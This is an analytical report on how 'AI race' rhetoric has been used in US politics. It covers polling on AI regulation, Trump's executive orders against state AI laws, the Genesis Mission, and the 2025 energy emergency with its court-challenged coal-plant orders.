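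No published experiment seems to have compared how "race", "arms race" and plain descriptions of AI affect support for regulation. Other messages about AI can change that support. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American respondents a positive message about AI's effect on the environment. The message lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising its adoption. A warning about China is a different argument, though, and might be more or less persuasive than a promise of benefits.

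### What voters say about the race

Polls can show how people rank the AI race against other aims, but not what they would think if they had never heard of it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 per cent rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 37 per cent gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House that the country was in a race it had to win.

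RAND did not ask respondents to weigh winning against anything else. When pollsters do, the answers look different. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. Most preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI development, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home.

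Other surveys had similar results. CISSM (2025), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, reported that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet bipartisan majorities favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. The journalist Rachyl Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that more people in a poll supported limits on AI than believed that leading China in technology is important. A coalition of creative organisations that campaigns on AI commissioned that poll, so it deserves less weight than the others.

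Other countries also combine competition over AI with support for regulating it. The seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the most support for regulation in China, Britain and the United States. People who thought AI very risky were also more likely to want regulation. Race framing has evidently not persuaded most Americans to stop supporting regulation, although support might be higher without it.

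### Executive action without the legislature

None of these researchers separately measured whether war or race language makes people readier to let the executive act alone. Panzeri and colleagues came closest. After reading their text on false news about the virus, respondents could agree that the government should decide by itself or that parliament should discuss every measure. Other options were to suspend personal liberties temporarily or to protect them always. But the researchers combined these choices with those from the five other scenarios, so the published comparison does not isolate the question about parliament.

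In Zhang and Dafoe's survey (GovAI, *Appendix C*), the US military was level with university researchers as the most trusted developers of AI. The federal government ranked near the bottom for managing AI, below technology companies as a group. A president who presents AI as a military matter might therefore benefit from the military's reputation. The survey did not test this, and a question about "the federal government" does not distinguish the president from Congress.

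Political scientists already have a method for testing whether race framing makes people more willing to accept a president acting alone. In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski found that Americans judged a president more harshly for pursuing a policy by acting alone than for pursuing it through legislation. Researchers could repeat this comparison with an order about AI companies, telling half the respondents that the order was part of a race with China. If those respondents objected less to the president acting alone, critics of race framing would have direct evidence for their argument. They now have to rely on indirect evidence from studies of alarm and of support for particular policies.

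### Does power change the words?

Experiments present the words before measuring opinion, but in politics the support may come first, because a president who already has the public and Congress behind him is freer to talk like a wartime leader. Noble (2024) makes this argument about real wars in *Fighting Words*. Noble argues that in peacetime a president has to win over people who disagree with him, and facts and analysis work better for that. A major war brings the president a larger and more obedient coalition, so he needs to mobilise supporters more than convert opponents, and he turns to moral and emotional language.

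Noble collected 27,149 presidential speeches from 1933 to 2023 and divided them into 478,364 paragraphs. He scored each paragraph on a scale from analytical to moral-emotional, using word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in space so that words used in similar ways lie close together. A list of 120 words, such as "empirical", marked the analytical end of the scale, and a list of 72, such as "heroic" and "vile", marked the moral-emotional end. Each paragraph's score depended on which end its words were closer to.

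After the invasion of Afghanistan began on 7 October 2001, George W. Bush's language became more moral-emotional by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The gap between presidents' rally speeches and their major national addresses is about half a standard deviation. Bush's language shifted about as much on domestic subjects as on foreign ones. When he spoke about government spending, for example, his most analytical paragraphs all came before the war, and four of the five most moral-emotional ones came after it began. Across the major wars since 1941, the average shift was smaller, at 0.07 standard deviations for foreign affairs and 0.08 for domestic policy.

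Noble checked nearly four million speeches in Congress to test an alternative explanation, that war makes all politicians more emotional, and found no systematic change of this kind. He also found that Bush became more emotional on domestic policy when more people approved of his handling of the war on terror, and more analytical as casualties mounted. We would expect this if the strength of his coalition shaped his language. But approval fell and casualties rose over the same years, and Noble warns that he cannot separate their effects from those of everything else that changed between 2001 and 2008.

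If Noble is right, anyone who finds war language alongside new executive power will tend to overestimate the language's effect, since a willing public and Congress could have produced both the language and the power. Several of the older cases fit this account. Roosevelt had offers of support before he spoke, and Congress passed the main drug law before Nixon declared his offensive. Carter's case fits badly, because he used war language when he still had to convince the public that there was a crisis.

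However, the argument does not automatically apply to rhetorical wars, because Noble measured moral and emotional language during real wars, and a speech can score high on his scale without any military metaphors. He also leaves open whether such language helps a president get bills through Congress, so his results do not rule out that rhetoric affects presidential power.

His explanation also depends on a war bringing the parties together, which competition over AI has not done in the United States. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans but only 34 per cent of Democrats said that being the leader in AI was important. A president who talks about an AI race therefore probably lacks the united support that Bush had in October 2001. Noble doubts that even the next real war would unite the parties, because they are now so far apart.

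## The AI race as an argument for fewer rules

Presidents who declared wars on domestic problems usually wanted the government to do more, but the Trump administration first used race framing to argue that the government should regulate AI companies less. The companies were making the same case. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's March 2025 advice to the government, in which the company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

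Davenport and Lloyd's thesis would not predict a demand for fewer rules. By the end of 2025, however, President Trump was citing the race as a reason to stop states from regulating AI, so an argument for freeing companies from rules had become a claim of federal executive power over state legislatures.

### Executive Order 14179 and "Winning the Race"

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered America's "global AI dominance". He gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

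Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws. That was enough, because a president can withdraw his predecessor's instructions to federal agencies. The order refers to leadership, dominance and AI free from "ideological bias", but does not contain the word "race". Republicans had already promised to repeal Biden's order in their July 2024 platform, so the administration probably did not need race framing for its most direct act of deregulation.

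The White House made the race official language in its action plan, *Winning the Race*, published on 23 July 2025. The plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI, which the country must win as it won the space race (quoted in Asia Times). According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In his preamble, Trump called the matter a "national security imperative" (quoted in Carvao, 2025), which brings the plan close to arms-race framing.

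Despite this language, the plan gave the president no new legal power. It lists more than 90 federal policy actions, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government itself. Under one recommendation, the Pentagon would negotiate agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in an emergency. The administration proposed to get that access by contract, although the Defense Production Act might already let a president demand it.

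The plan recommended withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI rules, but said that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass prudent laws. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had shown how little support there was for going further.

### The moratorium fails in Congress

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state and local laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions. Abiri recounts that the moratorium's supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had held a hearing that month titled "Winning the AI Race".

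Congress can override state law when it regulates interstate commerce, so it didn't need an emergency to impose the moratorium. The moratorium would also have given the president very little new power, since it didn't replace the state rules with federal ones.

Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules for budget bills. Republican governors and attorneys general of both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once a compromise had collapsed. Still, the AI race argument had not won enough support in the Senate to keep the ban. By November, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to pass it, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They could not get it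 into the annual defence bill.

### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He complained of fifty different sets of rules and singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force AI models to produce false results.

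A federal statute can preempt a state law, meaning that it overrides it, and so can a regulation that an agency issues under powers from Congress. A president's signature on an order cannot. Trump acknowledged this by telling his advisers to draft a bill. Until Congress passed one, he relied on three things the executive already controlled:

- The Attorney General was to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. It could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal regulations or was otherwise unlawful.
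- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose part of their money from BEAD, a broadband programme that Congress created in 2021. Other agencies were to consider making grants depend on a state's having no conflicting AI law, or on its promise not to enforce one while it received the money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.

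Trump cited the statutes behind the Commerce Department's policy role, the broadband programme and the FTC's ban on deception. He did not declare an emergency, and neither IEEPA nor the Defense Production Act gives the president a general power to cancel state regulation. If he had claimed the power to nullify state AI laws outright, his claim would have been weak under Justice Jackson's test, because Congress had just declined to block those laws. He avoided that problem by telling officials to sue states and attach conditions to federal funding.

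Each tool still had a weak legal basis. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law merely because it affected producers in other states. Federal regulations can override state AI laws, but few such regulations existed and the administration had been removing them. Congress normally has to set the conditions on federal grants, and Trump limited the broadband condition to what federal law allowed. Alan Butler, who directs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes EPIC's objections to each federal step that followed.

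Trump told his advisers that their bill should not override state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the bill, so they do not bind the task force or protect a state's grants.

The order therefore fits one part of the older criticism, that presidents take power from the states as well as from Congress. But Roosevelt and Johnson were building federal programmes, whereas in December 2025 the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI while offering almost no regulation of its own.

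### Lawsuits, grants and bills in 2026

The Justice Department's first case concerned Colorado's 2024 law, which required companies to make disclosures and prevent discrimination when AI helped decide on loans, college places or jobs. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. Brett Shumate, one of the department's senior lawyers, said that success in the AI race "will depend on removing barriers to innovation and adoption". The department's legal argument concerned equal protection, not a race against China. It alleged that Colorado violated this constitutional guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups while allowing them to discriminate to promote diversity.

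Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had considered an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Before any ruling, the legislature replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but it was hardly the only cause, because Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law and the state had already postponed it.

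In August the department also supported xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A federal judge refused to block the ban on 4 September. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company appealed. Neither case has yet settled whether federal AI policy can override a state law.

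The agencies have moved slowly. The Commerce Department's list was due by 11 March (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already repealed the law by then (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). Even a final statement would only set out the FTC's reading of its own statute, a reading that a court could reject.

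The broadband money may matter more. About $21 billion remained in the programme in September (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At a June hearing, the official in charge had promised guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, 2026, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*). On 30 September, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of it (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). A legislature that does not know what an AI law might cost its state has a reason to hesitate, even if no agency ever enforces the condition.

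Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's order six months earlier, with laws on children's use of chatbots, AI in employment and the prevention of catastrophes. States had dropped some broader bills, but mostly because governors thought those bills would burden the industry. State politicians evidently consider the cost of regulation to companies even without an order from the president.

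Congress has moved towards a bargain that differs from both the moratorium and the order. In March 2026 the White House asked it for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A bipartisan draft in June would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It would put new federal duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Developers would have to manage risks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States could not add obligations on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting.

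Obernolte used the aim of the 2025 orders to argue for regulation, saying the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

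### The Genesis Mission

The administration also used the race to justify a government project. On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. His order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), called for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Energy Department (2025), which leads the mission, wants to double the productivity of American research.

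The comparison with the Manhattan Project did not extend to the project's legal powers. In the 1940s the Army took land from farming families in Tennessee and Washington State and had first claim on scarce materials. Congress supplied the money, though most members did not know what it was for. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025) relied on the same general clause about the Constitution and the laws as Order 14179. It declared no emergency and gave the Energy Department no power to requisition property or have its orders filled before other customers'.

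According to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the department's task is to build an integrated AI platform that brings together existing federal computing resources. Companies and universities take part by agreement, and the work depends on money from Congress. Legally, the mission is more like Nixon's first drug office, which coordinated existing agencies, than the Manhattan Project.

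### Early warnings about race rhetoric

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, had warned about this kind of language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the dangers of talking about a race from those of being in one. Talk alone could spread insecurity, make cooperation harder and help start a real race. In a real race, developers would have reasons to neglect safety and governance, and the risk of conflict would rise. Victory could also be dangerous because it might concentrate power in the winning group.

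Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then, prominent companies and commentators were describing a contest between the United States and China for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He argued that these claims went well beyond the evidence about China's aims, and that acting on them could start such a contest.

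Since 2025, American officials have used the AI race as a reason to remove rules, which supports part of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 warning. It is harder to show that this rhetoric changed policy. The administration had ideological objections to Biden's order, the companies had a commercial interest in lighter regulation, and the Senate rejected the moratorium after hearing the race argument at length.

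### Abiri's case against deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, asks whether a country that wants to win the AI race would gain security by deregulating, leaving aside whether "race" is the right word. He calls the belief that deregulation would bring security the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three false premises.

The first premise is that faster development produces a durable lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last. He cites Stanford's AI Index, where the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. This is good evidence that rivals catch up with any particular model, but a benchmark percentage does not measure how long catching up takes or how much the difference matters in a war. In late 2026 the best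 Chinese models were still some months behind, and a country can keep a lead of a few months for years if it keeps producing better models.

Supporters of deregulation also assume that rules slow innovation. Abiri says that well-designed rules often help, because companies know what the law requires and investors face less uncertainty. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental law. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that good environmental rules can prompt innovations that offset part or all of the cost of compliance. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found in a 2017 review that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology.

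That research supports a more modest conclusion than Abiri's. If the costs are usually small, officials exaggerate when they treat every rule as a threat to American leadership, but that does not mean regulation speeds up AI. His claim that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" also leaves out the subsidies that helped both carmakers. Nor does he answer the complaint that fifty sets of state rules could burden a small company even if each set were sensible. A single federal law would answer that complaint without deregulation.

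The last premise is that moving faster makes a country safer on balance. Abiri disputes this over three time horizons, which he borrows from the 2023 Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In the near term, Abiri argues, deregulation makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. In the medium term, AI could help small groups make biological weapons, while governments dismantle safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, competitors would rush to deploy AGI that they could not control. Because each country's haste encourages the others, all of them end up less secure.

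The DNA example supports his case independently of the other examples. Screening applies to companies that sell genetic material, so it need not delay anyone who trains an AI model. A government could keep that safeguard while trying to win the race. Testing models before release is a harder case because it can delay developers, and the government clearly has to trade speed against safety only in that case.

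### Speed as a security need

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed case for speed in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into one or less. A lead of a few months at that point could become a decisive military advantage, even if rivals had closed such gaps quickly in earlier years. He also argued that a clear lead makes safety easier, because the leader can slow down to solve problems of control when the systems become dangerous. A country only weeks ahead could not risk slowing down.

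This answers Abiri's first premise better than his third. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, which gives some support to the wish for a clear lead. But a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. A government that has told the public for years that every delay helps China might find it hard to order one. And if China speeds up in response, the lead may never become large enough to allow a delay.

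Aschenbrenner thought that governments should intervene in AI companies. He wanted much stricter protection against espionage at their laboratories and expected the American government to take charge of developing the most powerful systems. Someone who believes that AI will decide the balance of military power has reason to oppose rules that slow the companies down, but even more reason to want the government to control what they build and who can obtain it.

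## The energy emergency declared in 2025

AI companies train and run their models in large data centres, which can need more electricity than the local grid has to spare. Officials who wanted to win an AI race therefore had a reason to intervene in the power supply. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared a national energy emergency. His order did not mention AI, but he and his officials soon cited AI to defend it. The Energy Department has since used emergency orders to keep ageing coal plants open. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the first of these orders because the department had not shown the kind of emergency the law requires.

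### Executive Order 14156

In Executive Order 14156, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump called the country's capacity to produce and move energy "far too inadequate". He blamed the previous administration and "dangerous State and local policies" in the Northeast and on the West Coast. He also accused hostile foreign actors of targeting American energy infrastructure, without naming a country. He came closest to mentioning AI when he warned that the situation would soon get much worse because of the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology". The order does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", "data center" or "China".

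Trump called the energy shortage an "unusual and extraordinary threat", which is the wording of IEEPA, but he did not invoke that law. The only emergency provision he formally made available was a military construction power he had used for the border wall in his first term. Otherwise, he told agencies to find and use emergency powers they already had. If they thought they needed the Defense Production Act or the government's power to take private land, they were to send him a recommendation.

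He defined "energy" as oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, "the kinetic movement of flowing water" and critical minerals. The definition covers hydroelectric dams but leaves out wind and solar power.

Officials connected energy to AI in speeches and hearings. Four days before the declaration, Doug Burgum, Trump's choice for interior secretary, told senators that without more round-the-clock power the country would lose the "AI arms race" to China. Three days after it, Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the United States needed to double its energy supply for AI, and that the emergency would let him approve power plants for data centres quickly. E&E News' *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense* emphasised the technology industry, while MeriTalk's *Trump’s Energy Orders Aim to Support Emerging Tech* described the declaration as mostly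 serving oil and gas production.

Trump first cited AI in the formal orders on 8 April 2025. In Executive Order 14262, on the reliability of the electric grid, he attributed a surge in demand partly to "the expansion of artificial intelligence data centers". He told the energy secretary to develop a process for issuing emergency orders and identifying power plants the country needed to keep. According to Kranz, the energy department had issued orders for six plants by January 2026 but had still not published that process.

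### Emergency orders for retiring power plants

The department relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order a plant to generate electricity during a war or when he determines that an emergency exists. The emergency may come from a sudden increase in demand, from a shortage of electricity, power plants, transmission lines, fuel or water, or from "other causes". The secretary must make this determination himself, whether or not the president has declared an emergency. An order that might conflict with environmental rules lasts at most 90 days, but he can renew it.

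Earlier secretaries had used the power sparingly. Kranz counts eight orders between 2020 and 2024, all in response to extreme weather and none lasting more than four days. Each time, a plant owner, grid operator or transmission company had asked for help.

Some older emergencies lasted longer, but the department knew what would end them. In 2005 it told a coal plant on the Potomac River to produce more power for Washington, D.C., but only while one of two transmission lines was out of service. The last order in that series was due to expire just after the planned completion of two new lines. From 2017 to 2019, a series of 90-day orders kept two coal units running at Yorktown, Virginia, until the grid operator reported that a transmission project was complete.

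Nobody formally requested the 2025 orders. In May the department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, and a week later it did the same for Eddystone, an oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania. In December it added coal plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. The Colorado unit had broken down eleven days before its order. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that the orders covered about 4,300 megawatts across six plants and that the department had let none of them lapse. In June 2026 the department also ordered a coal plant in Orlando, Florida, to stay open.

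Under the orders, grid operators must make sure that the units remain "available to operate", according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). The plants do not have to run all the time, but they still need staff, coal and maintenance to stay available.

### The J.H. Campbell plant

Campbell can generate about 1,420 megawatts. In 2021 its main owner, Consumers Energy, announced that it would close the plant on 31 May 2025, fifteen years early. The company bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant elsewhere in Michigan and planned further replacements. State regulators approved the closure, and so did the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in Michigan and across much of the Midwest. They had concluded that the new sources would be cheaper and cleaner and would more than replace the lost power.

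Eight days before the closure date, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay available until 21 August, citing risks to the power supply that summer. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, had warned that the MISO region was at "elevated risk" of running short of reserves when demand was high or generation was low.

In August 2025 Wright renewed the order, extended his argument to the rest of the year and added the growth of data centres for AI as a reason. In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-25-7* (2025) he noted that the plant had run at 61 per cent of its capacity in June. He renewed the order again in November 2025 and in February, May and August 2026.

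By the sixth order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* of 14 August 2026, data centres had become a large part of his case. NERC had found the region at high risk of shortfalls over the next five years, because new data centres were raising demand while older plants closed. Consumers Energy had agreed to supply one gigawatt to a single planned data centre and was discussing projects that might need nine. MISO had created a faster procedure for connecting new power plants, but the first of them were at least three years away. In January 2026 a winter storm had pushed the region into an emergency alert.

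Some of the other evidence was much weaker. Wright observed that more than twenty AI companies operated in Michigan, citing an online business list. An AI company's office need not use more electricity than any other office, and its models may run in another state. Wright also acknowledged that NERC had rated the region's risk for the winter of 2025–26 as normal.

Wright also argued that Campbell's steady output showed how vital the plant was. But it generated 1.43 million megawatt-hours between January and May 2026, only about 28 per cent of what it could have produced. Output alone doesn't show whether the plant was needed, because a reserve plant may matter on just a few days a year, and the grid operator also runs a plant when its power is cheaper than the alternatives.

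In a footnote to the sixth order, Wright wrote that a closed coal plant would be hard to restart, so Campbell had to keep operating for as long as he found that a shortage was likely to persist. By that reasoning, if data centres are going to increase demand for years, the emergency might last as long, with no date set for the plant to close.

Keeping the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open for the first 90 days cost $53 million net, or about $590,000 a day. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity markets, rejected consumer groups' argument that customers should not have to pay. By November 2026 the owner had spent more than $300 million on keeping it open, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026).

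### What counts as an emergency

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organisations challenged the first Campbell order in July 2025 in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit). At the hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyer, Robert Stander, said that the secretary did not have to wait for a blackout. According to S&P Global, he argued that Congress had given the secretary "sole discretion to determine how much risk is too much risk". Judge Cornelia Pillard asked him whether the power had any limits. Canary Media reported that the court also discussed climate change, which likewise builds up slowly and calls for action before the worst harm arrives. On the government's reading, a future secretary with different priorities could presumably declare climate change an emergency too.

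Three D.C. Circuit judges ruled unanimously against the Department of Energy on 11 September 2026 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Pillard wrote the opinion. Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026), in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*, called the ruling the first blow to the administration's series of coal orders.

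She began with the text of Section 202(c), which covers an "identified risk of a substantial energy supply shortfall" that calls for immediate action. She then looked at the two subsections before it. One helps states and utilities plan their electricity supply together, and the other lets the federal government order a connection or a sale of electricity if a state or utility asks. Congress put the emergency power after both, which suggested to her that it was a last resort.

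Pillard's third argument was historical. States have regulated power plants for almost a century, and they decide which ones to build and close. Federal officials had used section 202(c) for short crises such as storms and wartime blackouts, "not as a substitute for the states' long-term reliability planning". The department may therefore step in only when the states, their utilities and the regional grid organisations are unable or unwilling to respond.

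The first Campbell order did not meet this test. The Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy* summarises the court's objection that the department had pointed to the "mere possibility" of a shortfall without specifying how severe or likely it was, or when and where it might happen. *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quotes a further warning that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" and threatens the stability of the energy market.

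The D.C. Circuit went further than the Supreme Court's tariff decision seven months earlier, which did not decide whether there was an emergency, by interpreting the word "emergency" itself. It could do so because section 202(c) lists the causes of an emergency and belongs to a law that divides responsibility between the federal government and the states. The National Emergencies Act has no comparable text. Kranz recalls that in 2020 a federal judge declined to decide whether the border wall emergency was real because Congress had given courts "no guidance".

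On the court's reasoning, rising demand from data centres is ordinarily a problem for the states. If demand is forecast to rise over the next five years, there is time to build plants, buy power or postpone a closure, and state regulators can weigh the cost and pollution of each option. The ruling leaves open whether the department could justify a similar order with better evidence, such as proof that a large data centre was about to open in an area that could not supply it. The department might also argue that a state was "unwilling" to act. Trump's complaint about dangerous state policies suggests such an argument, but it would be hard to make about Michigan, whose regulators had approved replacements for Campbell.

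The court vacated only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier. It did not review the later orders, which included data-centre forecasts. Michigan had filed a separate petition against the second order in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Challenges Energy Department Power Plant Shutdown Delay* (2025). A 90-day emergency order will nearly always expire before a court can rule on it, while its replacement stays in force.

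### After the ruling

On 26 October 2026 the department asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had wrongly required the secretary to defer to the states. The states were divided over the ruling, even though it protected their authority. West Virginia and twelve others supported the department's request, and Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* quotes their objection that the panel had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid".

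On 13 November Wright issued a seventh order for Campbell, which runs from 15 November to 12 February 2027. By mid-November the full court had still not decided whether to hear the case. *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026) describes the new order as defiance. The legal position is less clear, because a request for rehearing normally postpones a judgment's formal effect, and this judgment had not forbidden new orders. But Wright was claiming the same power over the same plant two months after three judges had ruled that he had misread the statute.

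Wright said that keeping coal plants such as Campbell available had prevented blackouts and "likely saved lives". The environmental groups replied that nobody had shown Campbell was ever needed to prevent an outage. The Sierra Club, one of the groups that sued, said the orders for all the plants had by then cost electricity customers more than $600 million, over half of it for Campbell.

### Faster permits

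The Interior Department used the declared emergency to shorten environmental reviews. Federal law normally allows up to a year for an environmental assessment, which determines whether a project is likely to cause significant harm, and two years for the full impact statement required when such harm is likely. In April 2025 the department offered energy companies assessments in about 14 days and impact statements in about 28. It relied on a rule about urgent action in emergencies. Wind and solar projects did not qualify because the department used Trump's definition of energy, which excluded them.

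Kranz describes three early cases. The department approved the reopening and expansion of a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah eleven days after announcing the review. It did not ask for public comment and gave Native American tribes in the area one week to respond. It also let a Utah rail terminal increase its capacity from 20,000 to 100,000 barrels of crude oil a day. Officials approved that project on the day they published its assessment, which described consultation with tribes as "ongoing". In Wyoming, the department took 28 days to write the impact statement for a coal mine expansion.

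The uranium mine might eventually supply reactors that power data centres. The rail terminal sends oil towards Gulf Coast refineries, but oil produces less than 1 per cent of American electricity. The Wyoming mine will take months or years to increase its output and should then produce coal until 2039. These may be good projects, but none could relieve a shortage in 2025.

A coalition of states sued in May 2025, arguing that Trump directed agencies to use emergency procedures in situations those procedures do not cover. The states do not ask the court to decide whether there is a national energy emergency, a question courts are less willing to answer.

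### The Defense Production Act determinations

On 20 April 2026 Trump signed five determinations under Title III of the Defense Production Act, the part that pays for production. Mondaq's *President Trump Invokes DPA Title III for Fossil Fuel and Grid Expansion* lists grid equipment, natural gas, coal and petroleum among their subjects. The fifth determination concerned "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure". The Act has classed energy as a strategic material since 1980.

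Before the government spends Title III money, the president must normally find that the item is essential to national defence, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time, and that federal support is the most practical and cost-effective remedy. Trump made all three findings for large-scale infrastructure in the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026). He then cited the 2025 emergency and waived the requirement to make them, along with other conditions, including advance notice to Congress. He did the same for transformers, power lines and related equipment in the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026).

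The declaration was useful for the waiver, though perhaps not essential. The Act permits the waiver during a declared national emergency or when the president finds that a shortage would severely impair national defence. Trump claimed both grounds, so the waiver might survive even if the emergency ended.

The text of Determination 2026-09 mentions neither data centres nor AI, although some reports said that it covers data centres. The closest wording is "enabling infrastructure". A power plant built next to a data centre would easily fit the determination. But a data centre uses energy rather than supplying it, so the department would have to stretch the wording to pay for one.

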